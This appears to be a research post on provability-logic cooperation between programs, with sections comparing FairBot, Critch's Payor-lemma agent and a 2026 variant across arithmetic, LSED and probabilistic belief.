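The proof of Löb's theorem needs a Löb sentence in addition to the sentence the theorem is about. Here x already has the necessary structure, so this proof needs no second self-referential sentence.

Critch applied Payor's lemma to cooperation in a 2023 post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Let c be the sentence "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if and only if B(Bc → c). Each program checks whether believing that both will cooperate would be enough to make both cooperate. Since both use this condition, c ↔ B(Bc → c), and by the lemma both cooperate.

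LSED has distribution and necessitation, so it proves that these programs cooperate. The new definition is also safe, because if c is true at every world of a frame, then so is B(Bc → c), and the equivalence holds.

The programs can have different beliefs. Critch states his theorem for three agents with different proof systems and reads Bφ as "all three prove φ". If each system satisfies necessitation and distribution, so does this joint operator. In LSED, each agent can likewise have its own belief operator, with Bφ read as "both believe φ".

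The programs must still have a lot in common. The logic has to prove how each program decides, and each agent has to believe what the logic proves. Each agent's condition must also refer to the beliefs of the whole group, so agents that don't know who else is in the group can't use it. Critch estimates that proving cooperation this way takes about six lines, compared with 18 for a proof that first derives Löb's theorem.

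*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, gives a version for two programs, in which the first cooperates (p) if and only if B(Bp → q) and the second cooperates (q) if and only if B(Bq → p). If the first program defects at some world, an arrow leads from there to a world where Bp is true and q is false. Since the second program defects at that world, another arrow leads to a world where p is false. But Bp requires p to be true there, so the first program cannot defect at any world. This argument works on every frame and follows only two successive arrows, whereas the author's argument for a pair of FairBots needed four.

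### Cooperating with a defector

FairBot is valuable because it cooperates with programs like itself and defects against programs that would exploit it. In Ahrenbach's logic, Critch's program does only the first. Suppose its opponent always defects. Then c is false, and the logic can prove this from the opponent's code, so Bc → c is equivalent to ¬B⊥. Since ¬B⊥ follows from the consistency axiom, the logic proves Bc → c, and by necessitation the agent believes it. This meets the program's condition for cooperating, so it cooperates with the defector and gets nothing.

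A commenter on Critch's post noticed that a program of this kind would also cooperate if it could prove that no proof of cooperation exists. Others replied that Löb's theorem rules out such a proof, which is correct for arithmetic because arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So although Critch's proof of cooperation doesn't use Löb's theorem, the program's protection against defectors depends on it.

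The 2026 version does even worse in LSED, because merely describing a game between it and a constant defector makes the logic inconsistent. In that game, its definition is equivalent to p ↔ B¬Bp. LSED contains weak introspection, so B¬Bp implies ¬Bp, and therefore p implies ¬Bp. If the agent believed p, it would then believe ¬Bp, which would make ¬Bp true. So the agent does not believe p. By necessitation it believes ¬Bp, so p is true, and by necessitation again the agent believes p, which is a contradiction.

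The table compares the three programs. The columns for arithmetic assume that it proves only true sentences.

| First program cooperates if | Against its own kind, in arithmetic | Against a defector, in arithmetic | Against its own kind, in LSED | Against a defector, in LSED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bq (FairBot) | Cooperates | Defects | Not settled | Defects |
| B(Bc → c) (Critch 2023) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
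| B(Bp → q) (2026 version) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Contradiction |

A more sophisticated program would not help. Suppose a program decides by what it believes about the two players' actions, and LSED proves that it defects against a constant defector. If its definition can be satisfied in the model with one world, then "both defect" satisfies it there. When two copies meet, each can again face a defecting opponent, so "both defect" satisfies both definitions. LSED therefore can't prove that the copies cooperate.

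So Ahrenbach's question has a mixed answer. Agents using his logic can provably cooperate with each other, but only by following a rule that would also make them cooperate with a constant defector. FairBots in his logic are safe from a constant defector, but whether they cooperate with each other depends on beliefs that the logic does not determine. Two people who trust each other might well have the beliefs needed for cooperation, perhaps because they promised to cooperate, but their trust would then come from the promise rather than the logic.

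This limit applies to KD and KD45 as well as LSED. By a theorem that David Makinson published in 1971, every consistent logic of belief with distribution, necessitation and the consistency axiom holds in the model with one world. The argument doesn't apply to GL, whose frames have no world with an arrow to itself. FairBot can cooperate selectively because GL lacks the consistency axiom.

### Is it the same program?

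*Is there only one FairBot?* points out that the 2026 program's definition is equivalent to FairBot's in GL. The July follow-up to the March 2026 post is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

Löb's theorem is one reason the two programs behave the same in logics that have it. Any program that believes q also believes Bp → q. For the converse, suppose that FairBot believes Bp → q. If it believed q, it would cooperate, and by positive introspection it would believe that it cooperates. FairBot can derive this, so it infers Bq → q from Bp → q. By Löb's theorem it then believes q. This argument fails in LSED, which lacks both positive introspection and Löb's theorem, and the two programs behave differently there.

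In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor proposed further ways for programs to cooperate, but he later added that they might be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought. In one of them, the first program cooperates if and only if it proves p → q, and the second cooperates if it proves p. The argument that they cooperate uses positive introspection, so it can't be made in LSED.

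### Beliefs with probabilities

Payor's lemma may be more useful than Löb's theorem for uncertain agents. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post from November 2025, argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem depends too much on exactly what the agents can prove. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* gives the example of a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Like FairBot, this program is unexploitable and cooperates with copies of itself. But PrudentBot defects against it, because proving that the program defects against a constant defector requires a stronger assumption than PrudentBot uses.

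Suppose that Bφ now means "the agent gives φ a probability above 90%". Löb's theorem fails on this reading. For example, Zoe thinks it very unlikely that there is a dog in her yard, and she is nearly certain that she thinks so. She is therefore nearly certain of the conditional "if I think it more than 90% likely that there is a dog in my yard, then there is one", because its "if" part is almost certainly false. But she doesn't believe there is a dog in her yard.

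Distribution fails too, because small doubts add up. But the proof of Payor's lemma uses distribution only in its first step, where the agent moves from x to a single consequence of x. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) therefore replaces distribution with a weaker rule: if the logic proves φ → ψ, it proves that ψ is at least as probable as φ. This rule and the rule that whatever the logic proves has probability 1 are enough to prove the lemma. The lemma also holds for belief defined as ¬K¬K, which obeys necessitation and the weaker rule.

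In answer to a question raised in the post, these rules remain consistent with self-reference when one adds further laws of probability, for instance that a contradiction has probability 0. The proof uses Gorbow's method of revision. It starts with any assignment of probabilities, and each later stage gives probability 1 to the sentences that were true at the stage before and 0 to all others. The laws of probability hold at every stage after the first. Each use of one of the two rules can delay by one stage the point from which a theorem holds. As in Gorbow's own consistency proof, every theorem is therefore true from some stage on, so none is a contradiction.

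Other results are less definite. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) derives a version of the lemma in an existing logic of self-referential probability, but its author later described the framing as "somewhat confused". *Comparing Payor & Löb* looks for a general way to use the lemma to choose actions but doesn't find one for uncertain agents. *Payor’s Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation as a possibility.

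Even if the lemma holds, defectors can still exploit an uncertain agent. The logic proves that a contradiction has probability 0, so the agent is certain that it doesn't assign a contradiction a probability above 90%. Against a program that always defects, this certainty satisfies Critch's condition, so the agent cooperates. The argument against cleverer programs also applies, with probability 1 assigned to whatever is true in the one-world model and 0 to whatever is false.
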